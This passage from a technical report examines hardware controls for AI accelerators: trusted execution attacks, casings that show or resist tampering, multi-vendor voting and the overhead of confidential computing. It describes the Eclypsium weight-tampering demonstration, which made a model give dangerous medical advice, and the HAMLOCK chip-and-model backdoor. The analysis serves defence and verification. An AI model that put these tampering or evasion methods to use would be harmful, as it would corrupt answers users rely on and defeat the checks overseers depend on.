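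The standard for encrypting PCIe links has had flaws too. In December 2025 the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard disclosed three, which Intel engineers had found. In certain circumstances, a receiver could accept packets in the wrong order, or act on old data after a timeout or a change of keys. The standard did not require receivers to make every check needed to confirm that data is fresh, though the encryption itself remained intact. The unprotected queue pointers that Gu and colleagues found on the H100 were a similar flaw.

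| Attack | Assumption that failed | What the attacker needs | Products affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Memory returns the data that the CPU last stored at an address | Physical access and about 50 dollars of parts | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Makers regard physical attacks as out of scope |
| WireTap | Encrypted memory traffic reveals nothing useful | Physical access and about 1,000 dollars of equipment | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel regards physical attacks as out of scope |
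| TEE.fail | The same, on newer memory | Physical access, control of the kernel and less than 1,000 dollars of equipment | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, indirectly, NVIDIA's protected mode | No mitigations planned |
| AMD microcode flaw | The CPU accepts only AMD's microcode | Administrator's access | AMD server CPUs | Updates from AMD |
| PCIe flaws | The receiver notices reordered or outdated packets | Physical or low-level access to the link | Some Intel Xeon 6 and AMD EPYC 9005 servers | A correction to the standard and firmware updates |

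Manufacturers can fix many software flaws with an update, and attestation lets a verifier reject machines that have not installed it. There is no update for the memory attacks that a verifier could require.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

An attacker who can change the model while it is running may not need a key. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published a demonstration of this on an NVIDIA computing platform. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes it as a joint project with NVIDIA.

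Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a report from CNN, explains that the attacker usually needs to be on a network with access to the server's data processing unit (DPU) or baseboard management controller (BMC). The DPU is a network card with its own processors, and the BMC is a small computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. From the DPU, the attacker can read and modify the server's memory, including the model's weights.

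Eclypsium's researchers remotely changed one model's weights, greatly increasing the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay home instead of going to the hospital. The attack took less than a minute and gave the user no sign that anything had changed.

A real attacker might prefer something less obvious. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes a report in which Eclypsium warns that a subtle change could make a model choose "an unsafe dependency", meaning outside software with known dangers. A programmer might not notice this for months.

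The attack worked only when certain security settings were disabled. An NVIDIA spokesperson called the scenarios hypothetical, said the industry already knew about them and pointed out that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent hardware experts found the results credible, and one, Joe FitzPatrick, considered the method fundamentally the same as earlier direct memory access attacks. So the demonstration is better evidence of how much damage a badly configured server allows than of a new kind of flaw.

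Attackers can also get into the management controllers (BMCs) in other ways. NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and developed nine working exploits, according to *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. The researcher HD Moore disclosed more BMC flaws in the summer of 2026.

The accelerator's attestation report would probably not have revealed the altered weights, because it covers firmware and settings. A signed receipt containing the model's hash would also have looked normal, because the weights were correct when the server loaded them. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* explains that the DPU and its BMC can sign measurements of their own firmware. These measurements would expose modified firmware if somebody requested them, but not an intruder who used a stolen password and left the firmware alone. According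 to Superuser, a combined report on the CPU, accelerator, network card and storage is still in development.

The protected mode is more promising than the report about it. NVIDIA states that memory encryption prevents the host from accessing the weights while a protected workload is running, which should block Eclypsium's attack. Repeating the attack with this mode switched on would be a useful test. Recomputation could also detect the attack, because the declared weights would not reproduce the altered answers, but only if an auditor sampled one of those answers.

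The demonstration also bears on the flexHEG proposal, in which Petrie and Aarne want to put the interlock on the network card, partly because such a card can read the accelerator's memory. Eclypsium used a DPU, which is that kind of card, to rewrite a model. A guarantee processor on the network card therefore needs to be able to read the memory but not write to it, and something other than the processor's own firmware must enforce that limit. Otherwise, a flaw in the processor would let an attacker change the model it checks.

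### Casings that show or resist tampering

TEE.fail's interposer works only if someone can reach the memory, so the obvious defence is a sealed casing. Petrie and Aarne describe three kinds.

A tamper-evident casing shows whether somebody has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and continuous video that inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials. They concede that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being detected. If the seals work, a few random inspections would probably reveal tampering on that scale. For example, if an operator has tampered with 1,000 of 10,000 accelerators, inspecting 30 at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with.

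To steal a key, an attacker may need to open only one chip, and the same inspection would then have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. So although tamper evidence is a good defence against the secret use of many chips, it is a poor defence against the theft of a single key unless recipients tie each key to one registered device and limit what they accept from it.

A tamper-responsive casing reacts during an attack. A fine conductive mesh runs through its walls, and a circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody drills through it. Other sensors can watch for radiation, lasers, unusual voltages and sudden changes in temperature. The sensors need a battery, or an attacker could disconnect the power first. Several independent sensors should be able to trigger the response, so that disabling one does not prevent it.

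If the aim is to protect secrets, the device erases its keys and data. Each device should also send a regular "all OK" signal so that others learn when one has stopped. If the aim is to prevent forbidden use later, erasing the keys may not be enough, and the device has to destroy the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this: capacitors that send a damaging surge through the chip, thousands of tiny one-time switches that permanently disable it, and a thin layer of material that burns through critical parts. Only the capacitors seem suitable for existing accelerators, because the switches must be part of the chip's design and the burning layer is experimental.

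The third kind of casing uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from the electrical characteristics of the casing's mesh. No two meshes have exactly the same characteristics, so the device measures its own mesh and calculates the key each time it needs the key. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer recover the key. This design needs no battery, and there is no stored key to steal while the device is off.

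However, calculating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The device also has to load the key into its circuits to use it, and an attacker who can probe those circuits could read it. The key can only be used for enforcement if it protects something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware. But one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy of the firmware that would work on every device.

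### What certified devices have achieved

Banks have long kept keys in small sealed processors, and the US government's FIPS 140 standard defines four levels of security for such devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating in April 2025, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but their makers reveal little about how they work, so few outsiders can have tested them thoroughly. Such secrecy is common in hardware security, and it conflicts with the openness that rival governments would want from a guarantee processor.

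Petrie and Aarne also note that researchers broke an older IBM coprocessor. The best-known case is the IBM 4758, from which Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys in 2001. They exploited a flaw in the commands that bank software used to manage keys, working through the device's normal connection without opening the casing. Even a perfect enclosure would not protect a guarantee processor whose firmware had such a flaw.

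An attacker can also disturb the power supply briefly at the right moment, which can make some chips skip the check on their firmware's signature and start with unauthorised code. Designers can make the chip repeat important checks and compare the results, but they have to anticipate the attack for any such defence to work.

### Heat and repairs

The certified devices are smaller than AI accelerators and give off less heat. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to pass through the casing. If the protective layer sits between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it also surrounds the cooling plate, air or liquid has to pass through it, and any opening for air may also let in a probe.

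Petrie and Aarne suggest making the air pass through a metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, with radio sensors to detect any change in the foam's shape. The published prototype of the sensor was tested only against metal probes. Liquid cooling looks easier to combine with a seal. A closed loop could carry heat to the wall, where a heat exchanger would pass the heat to a second loop outside without any coolant crossing it.

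Repairs are harder to reconcile with a seal. A casing around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but it encloses more parts that can fail. If each accelerator had a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, a rack of 72 would have a 77 per cent chance of at least one failure. Technicians who open the rack to replace a failed accelerator could also install an interposer, so inspectors would have to watch them and reseal the rack.

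The alternative is to include spares and leave broken chips in place. At the same failure rate, five or six of the 72 would fail within four years. Racks like NVIDIA's, in which every accelerator connects to central switches, can work around a missing chip fairly easily. Google's TPUs are connected in a grid, where a failed chip disrupts the routes that pass through it.

### Chips altered before delivery

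A casing does not help if the chip inside was already compromised when the factory sealed it. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips have entered global distribution channels. Attestation should catch many of these, because a counterfeiter lacks a key that the manufacturer has certified, but it does not protect against a chip that was altered at the factory and then given a genuine certificate.

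Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes what such a chip might do. Researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida built an attack called HAMLOCK, which splits a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. They changed the weights of at most three neurons so that a hidden trigger in an image produced unusually high values. A small circuit added to the chip detects those values, and a second one forces the model to give the attacker's answer.

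On the altered chip, the simplest version misclassified every image with the trigger, across all four datasets. On other hardware, the same model got fewer than 1 per cent of those images wrong because of the trigger, so two programs that search for backdoors in models found nothing. The experiments used image classifiers, and the attacker has to alter both the model and the chip. The result is still worrying for attestation, because the chip could have a valid certificate and the weights could match their published hash. Repeating the computation on a different make of chip would expose the difference in output, but only if the input contained the trigger.

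Inspectors may also miss changes to the circuit itself. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a factory could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without altering any wire or visible shape. One of their examples weakened a random number generator so that an attacker could guess the keys it produced, though the generator still passed its tests. Other researchers later detected this kind of change with an electron microscope, so inspectors who have one and know what to look for can find it.

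Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for three decades. To confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design, they need electronics that measure its radiation and show only a red or green light. The host fears that the device will leak the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has built in a way to force a green light. Several governments have demonstrated prototypes, but no treaty has yet relied on such a device to confirm a warhead. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, then at Princeton, built a prototype around a processor from the 1970s, because nobody at that time would have planted a backdoor for warhead inspections. Electronics that old are too slow for an interlock that has to supervise traffic at 100 gigabytes per second.

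### Open designs, inspection and voting

The flexHEG proposal addresses these doubts with open designs, scans of randomly chosen chips, FPGAs and processors from several manufacturers. Random scans are likely to find altered chips only if many chips have been altered, but an attacker might need only one in the right server.

FPGAs make it harder to plant a malicious circuit during manufacturing, because the manufacturer does not know which part of the chip will later hold the key or check a signature. Petrie and Aarne suggest also varying the configuration between devices while keeping the same logic. An attacker would then have to plant a circuit that worked wherever the sensitive function ended up.

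Voting limits the damage from any one manufacturer. Let p be the chance that an adversary controls a given manufacturer, and suppose the three are independent. With a two-out-of-three vote, the adversary can forge an approval with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each of the three processors independently has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least two are dishonest and can forge a majority vote is 2.8 per cent. Requiring all three to agree would reduce the chance of forgery to 0.1 per cent, but any one dishonest processor could then halt the accelerator, and the chance of having at least one is 27 per cent. A verifier who fears forgery would therefore prefer unanimity, but an owner who fears sabotage would prefer the majority vote.

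The calculation is too optimistic if the manufacturers share a supplier, a factory or design software, because one compromise could affect them all. The component that counts the votes is another weak point. If it holds the only signing key, whoever controls it can ignore the processors. It would be safer for each processor to sign with its own key and for the recipient to count the signatures. A thief would then need at least two keys from different designs, so voting would protect against key theft as well as hidden backdoors.

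### How much protection each adversary requires

Existing technology can protect well against a remote intruder. Storing keys in hardware, using the protected mode, installing updates promptly and putting the management controllers on a separate network would block most of the software routes described above. A remote intruder also cannot install an interposer, which the cheapest attacks require. The greatest risks are undiscovered flaws and protections that someone has switched off.

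A dishonest operator is much harder to stop. Petrie and Aarne thought in April 2025 that trusted execution environments might be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. TEE.fail, published six months later, weakens that argument, because a few trusted employees could carry out the attack in minutes with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars. A regulator would therefore need sealed casings, surprise inspections, a register that ties each key to one device, and penalties that deter cheating. A private customer has less power to inspect, so it might do better to choose an operator whose staff cannot access the servers unobserved.

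A state cheating in secret can practise tampering with copies of the same casing until it leaves no trace, and it may be able to corrupt a factory or the company that issues certificates. The checks therefore shouldn't depend on any single key. Using processors from rival countries, seals that each side designs for itself and recomputation on each side's own hardware would force the state to defeat several unrelated defences at once. Network taps sign their hashes too, so inspectors would have to guard them, but there are far fewer taps than accelerators. This combination could plausibly deter large violations, though it offers much less protection against the theft of a few secrets.

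If a state openly tries to disable the controls, the enclosure has to destroy the accelerator before specialists succeed. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but the work required per device is unknown, and it matters more than whether a break is possible. If each device took a specialist two weeks, 100,000 accelerators would require about 4,000 person-years, which might delay a government long enough for others to respond. If the specialists found a firmware flaw that they could exploit in a minute per device, there would be almost no delay.

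## Can all traffic be checked at full speed and acceptable cost?

Hardware that can withstand an attack also has to keep up with the accelerator it protects. If checks make every chip 5 per cent slower, an operator with 100,000 accelerators loses the equivalent of 5,000 of them. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations and 20 per cent with high-level support.

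The cost depends on how many bytes the intermediary has to protect and how often the accelerator has to wait for it. Measurements suggest the waiting affects the cost more.

### Encrypting every byte

Petrie and Aarne estimated how much computing it would take to protect all of an H100's traffic with AES-GCM. With a 256-bit key, AES puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so protecting a link that carries B bytes per second would take up

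share of computing power = 75 × B / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

The table gives their results for the H100 and the same calculation for the newer B300, using speeds that Yin and Wang measured in 2026.

| Traffic | H100 speed | Share | B300 speed in tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 113 GB/s (both directions) | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% | 510 GB/s | 2% |
| The accelerator's memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% | 3,156 GB/s | 15% |

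Petrie and Aarne's formula for PCIe repeats the memory speed by mistake, but their answer of 0.5 per cent is correct for 128 GB/s. The B300 shares are relative to 1.57 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. They would be about half as large if eight-bit arithmetic ran twice as fast, as it does on the H100, and larger if the tests did not run the links at full speed. The result changes little on the newer chip because it depends on the ratio of traffic to computing power, and both have grown.

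These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the count of 75 operations is rough and few links are full all the time. More importantly, an accelerator gets its peak speed from circuits that multiply matrices, and these circuits are poorly suited to AES. Encrypting in software on the accelerator would therefore have a higher overhead than the table suggests, while a circuit designed for AES could have a much lower one.

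Ordinary processors encrypt too slowly to replace such a circuit. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of their server's CPU could encrypt at most about 13.9 gigabytes per second, so encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic alone would take about 65 cores. The fastest network cards that Petrie and Aarne describe are also too slow, since an interlock on NVLink would need nine times their encryption capacity and one in the memory would need 30 times.

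Encryption need not add much delay. The AES stream does not depend on the data, so the hardware can prepare it before the data arrive and then combine the two almost instantly. The authentication tag follows a little later, so a receiver that checks the tag before using the data still has to wait for it.

### Checking a random fraction of the blocks

If an interlock cannot encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a random selection of blocks:

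1. When two devices set up a connection, they use public-key cryptography to share a secret key and a random seed.
2. The seed tells the sender which blocks will get real tags, for example by determining how many blocks to skip each time.
3. The sender attaches what looks like a tag to every block, but only the selected blocks have real ones.
4. The receiver uses the seed to find the real tags and checks a random fraction of them.

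Checking only a fraction of the traffic saves work and prevents an attacker who owns a flexHEG device from using it to test whether a particular change will go unnoticed.

Suppose a share s of the blocks has real tags and the receiver checks a share c of those. Each altered block then has a probability sc of being caught, and m altered blocks all escape with probability

P(escape) = (1 − sc)^m

If s and c are both 0.1, the chances of detection are:

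| Altered blocks | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The sender computes only a tenth of the tags, which would reduce the NVLink estimate from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less. This protects well against bulk smuggling. A 100-gigabyte model fills 25 million four-kilobyte blocks, and an attacker who smuggled in even 500 of them would almost certainly be caught.

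This scheme protects very poorly against a single decisive change. The pharmacist's answer of "4 grams" fits in one block, and someone who changed it to "8 grams" would go undetected 99 times in 100. The attacker can also read the traffic to find the block worth changing, because the scheme does not encrypt the data. Raising s and c helps, but a 95 per cent chance of catching one altered block would require checking 95 per cent of all blocks, which removes nearly all the savings.

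As a partial solution, Petrie and Aarne propose marking some blocks as high priority and always authenticating them. They suggest doing this for the records of computation that interlocks exchange. Prompts and answers could be handled the same way with almost no overhead, since each accelerator in Cankaya's hypothetical fleet would receive only about four kilobytes of requests per second. The receiver would have to know in advance which kinds of message need a tag. Otherwise an attacker could relabel a forged answer as an ordinary block.

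The choice of which blocks get real tags also has to stay secret. If the encryption circuit drew more power whenever it made a real tag, an attacker could measure the difference and alter only the other blocks. Petrie and Aarne would therefore keep the circuit running all the time. They would also make the response to a bad tag somewhat unpredictable, so that an attacker could not sacrifice one device to learn which changes get through.

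### How much slower protected mode is

By the estimate above, encrypting PCIe traffic should take only 0.5 per cent of an accelerator's computing power, but the measured slowdown in NVIDIA's protected mode ranges from almost nothing to more than half.

The most favourable results come from tests NVIDIA published in 2026. The company ran Qwen3.5-397B, a 397-billion-parameter model, on a B300 server with software tuned for protected mode. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, throughput (the number of tokens generated per second) fell by 1.0 to 3.6 per cent. With inputs of 1,024 tokens, it fell by 2.0 to 7.5 per cent, with the largest drop at 128 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, but only two of its 14 results reached that level.

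Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai tested the same model on eight B200s. With 32 requests at once and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, they measured a loss of 8.3 per cent, compared with NVIDIA's 1.0 per cent. Their answers were a quarter as long as NVIDIA's and they had turned off two optimisations, but the gap still shows how much the reported loss depends on the choice of workload.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Mozilla's Anonym team tested two smaller models on a single H100 in Google's cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, measured as a share of the slower speed. Measured as a share of the normal speed, as NVIDIA does, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent.

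| Measured by | Hardware and software | Throughput lost | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% | 7.5%, with 128 requests at once |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s, tuned software | About 1–3% | 14.4%, with answers of only 256 tokens |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% | 38.9%, with 64 requests at once |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, mostly standard software | 1–28% | 2.4 times slower, with one request at a time |
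| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15.0–17.5% | First token after 20.8 seconds instead of 2.9 |

The wait in the last row was long because, with 32 requests in progress, the H100 had no spare capacity in protected mode and requests queued. In normal mode it could still take more. At 40 requests both modes were near their limits, and the difference in waiting time fell to 9.7 per cent. An operator who tested only a lightly loaded server might therefore buy too few accelerators. Wang and colleagues recommend 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity as a starting point. NVIDIA's table omits the time to the first token, the delay users notice most.

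Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once, so small differences between their results mean little. The large slowdowns they measured are more convincing, because they traced the causes and recovered much of the lost speed.

### Why small tasks and large transfers suffer most

The calculation itself runs at nearly full speed in protected mode. On a B300, matrix multiplication reached 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The delays occur when commands and data move between the CPU and the accelerator.

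In protected mode, every kernel launch takes longer by a fixed amount because the command travels through an encrypted channel. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch in normal mode and 15.7 in protected mode. The extra 12 microseconds barely matter for a kernel that runs for 10 milliseconds, but they add 60 per cent to the time of one that runs for 20 microseconds.

Generating text requires many short kernels. In Asad and Grunseid's imitation of a language model, a round of tokens took 2.6 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.4 in protected mode when the CPU submitted all 181 launches separately. The increase is about 20 microseconds per launch, so 12 microseconds is a minimum. When they combined the launches into a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence that the CPU submits in one go, the difference shrank to 4 per cent. Larger batches also help, because all the requests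 in a batch share one fixed delay.

Large transfers are slower because the CPU has to encrypt or decrypt everything it exchanges with the accelerator. Yin and Wang found that copies to a B300 slowed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid found that about one CPU core at a time did the encryption for each accelerator, and adding more threads did not help. The slowdown makes little difference once the weights are in the accelerator's memory, but it matters a lot for a service that keeps its records of earlier conversations in the CPU's memory and copies them back when a user returns. In one test of this setup, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

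Software usually lets the accelerator start its next step while data is being copied, which hides the copying time. In protected mode, the CPU program has to wait for each copy to finish, and the accelerator may sit idle. In a test by Yin and Wang, throughput fell by 26 per cent, and 1,138 small copies accounted for almost all of the delay. Each took about 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03.

This is why tuned software does so much better. Yin and Wang turned off a scheduling feature meant to overlap copying with computation, and the wait in the returning-user test fell from 935 to 413 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid kept the overlap but moved the waiting to a separate thread, which reduced the time per token on one accelerator from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in normal mode. They note that this change is not yet standard in the common serving programs, so many operators will not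 get the results NVIDIA advertises.

Faster chips can make the relative loss worse. The same software lost about 10 per cent on an RTX Pro 6000, a less powerful Blackwell chip, and about 26 per cent on a B300. The B300 finished its calculations sooner but spent as long waiting for the CPU. NVIDIA has announced direct PCIe encryption for Blackwell, which should remove much of this delay, but the servers in these tests did not yet have the support it needs.

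Attestation seems to add very little overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) compared a system with an extra attestation layer against an ordinary confidential virtual machine, both using an H200, and found no additional slowdown during inference.

### Several accelerators and training

When a model runs on several accelerators, encrypting NVLink slows the transfers between them, and better software can reduce the slowdown but not remove it. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption cut the raw transfer speed between accelerators by 11 to 18 per cent and made small writes take about four times as long. The operation in which accelerators add up their partial results slowed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is a drop of 16 per cent, although they report it as 10.

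An operator can reduce this loss by splitting a model among fewer chips. Running one large model on four accelerators instead of eight cut the loss from about 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent. It also kept 94 per cent of the throughput, because that model gained little from the other four accelerators.

Training requires much more communication. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight accelerators, each training step took 11 to 13 per cent longer in protected mode, and 24 per cent longer in a run with an eight-bit number format. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept most of these slowdowns only with high-level support.

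All these measurements come from single servers, while the largest training runs, which would matter most for a regulator or treaty, use thousands. Because protected mode blocks network cards from the accelerator's memory, data moving between servers have to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds, but it could be a great deal because the encrypted connection between CPU and accelerator is so slow.

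### Checking messages in hardware

An interlock could avoid some of these delays by encrypting in its own circuits instead of relying on the CPU. A smaller device provides evidence that inline checks can be fast. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* (Cliche, Brock and colleagues) describes a validator on an AMD chip that combines ordinary processors with an FPGA. Software turns a formal grammar for valid messages, such as the rules of the common text format JSON, into a circuit. The circuit checks messages as they pass from one virtual machine to another, and malicious software on the processors cannot bypass it.

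Cliche and colleagues report up to seven times the throughput of ordinary UDP/IP networking for messages of "tactical length" and up to four times for larger ones. Inspecting data therefore need not slow it down if the circuit replaces several layers of software. But these figures are relative to networking software, and they don't come close to proving that such a circuit could handle 100 gigabytes per second.

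The method also works for only part of an accelerator's traffic. A circuit can check the format of prompts, commands and logs. But weights and partial results are long lists of numbers in which almost any sequence of bits is valid, so an altered list would pass the check.

### How soon each design could be in place

The designs differ even more in how long they would take to deploy.

| Design | Estimated time | Whose cooperation it needs |
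|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's protected mode | Available now | The operator, the CPU's maker and NVIDIA |
| Network taps and recomputation | Weeks or months, as a target | The operator and inspectors from both sides |
| flexHEG added to existing machines | 2–4 years, if integration is easy | The operator and the network card's maker, and probably NVIDIA for access to memory |
| flexHEG built into the accelerator | 3.7–7.9 years | The accelerator's designer |

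Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the built-in version of the hardware to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work, a range based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips has been growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and at that rate today's chips will make up only about a tenth of the total in 2.7 years. If growth slows, unmodified chips will matter for longer.

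The estimate of two to four years for a retrofit assumes that the new parts fit current machines and workloads without much trouble. If they don't, Petrie and Aarne expect that deployment will have to wait for the accelerator designers. A firmware update could be faster than new hardware, but it also requires the manufacturer's help.

It is too early to judge either estimate. Counting from their publication in April 2025, the retrofit would arrive between April 2027 and April 2029, while the estimate for the built-in version runs from when a manufacturer begins work. The schedule is already tight. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG deployed at scale by 2027 so that it can be part of the large data centres planned for this decade, and only the shortest retrofit estimate meets that date. The 2024 memo's target date for prototypes has also passed, and none of the prototypes described earlier put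 an interlock in front of a current accelerator.

NVIDIA's own features have progressed faster. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could report only that encrypted NVLink might be possible on Blackwell. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had measured it on eight accelerators. NVIDIA had presumably designed the circuits well before 2025, so the whole project took more than a year. Still, the progress suggests that security hardware arrives sooner when the chip maker's paying customers want it.

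The target of weeks or months for network taps covers only installation. Engineers would first have to finish and test the system, and the two governments would have to agree on the terms of inspection, which could easily take longer than the engineering.
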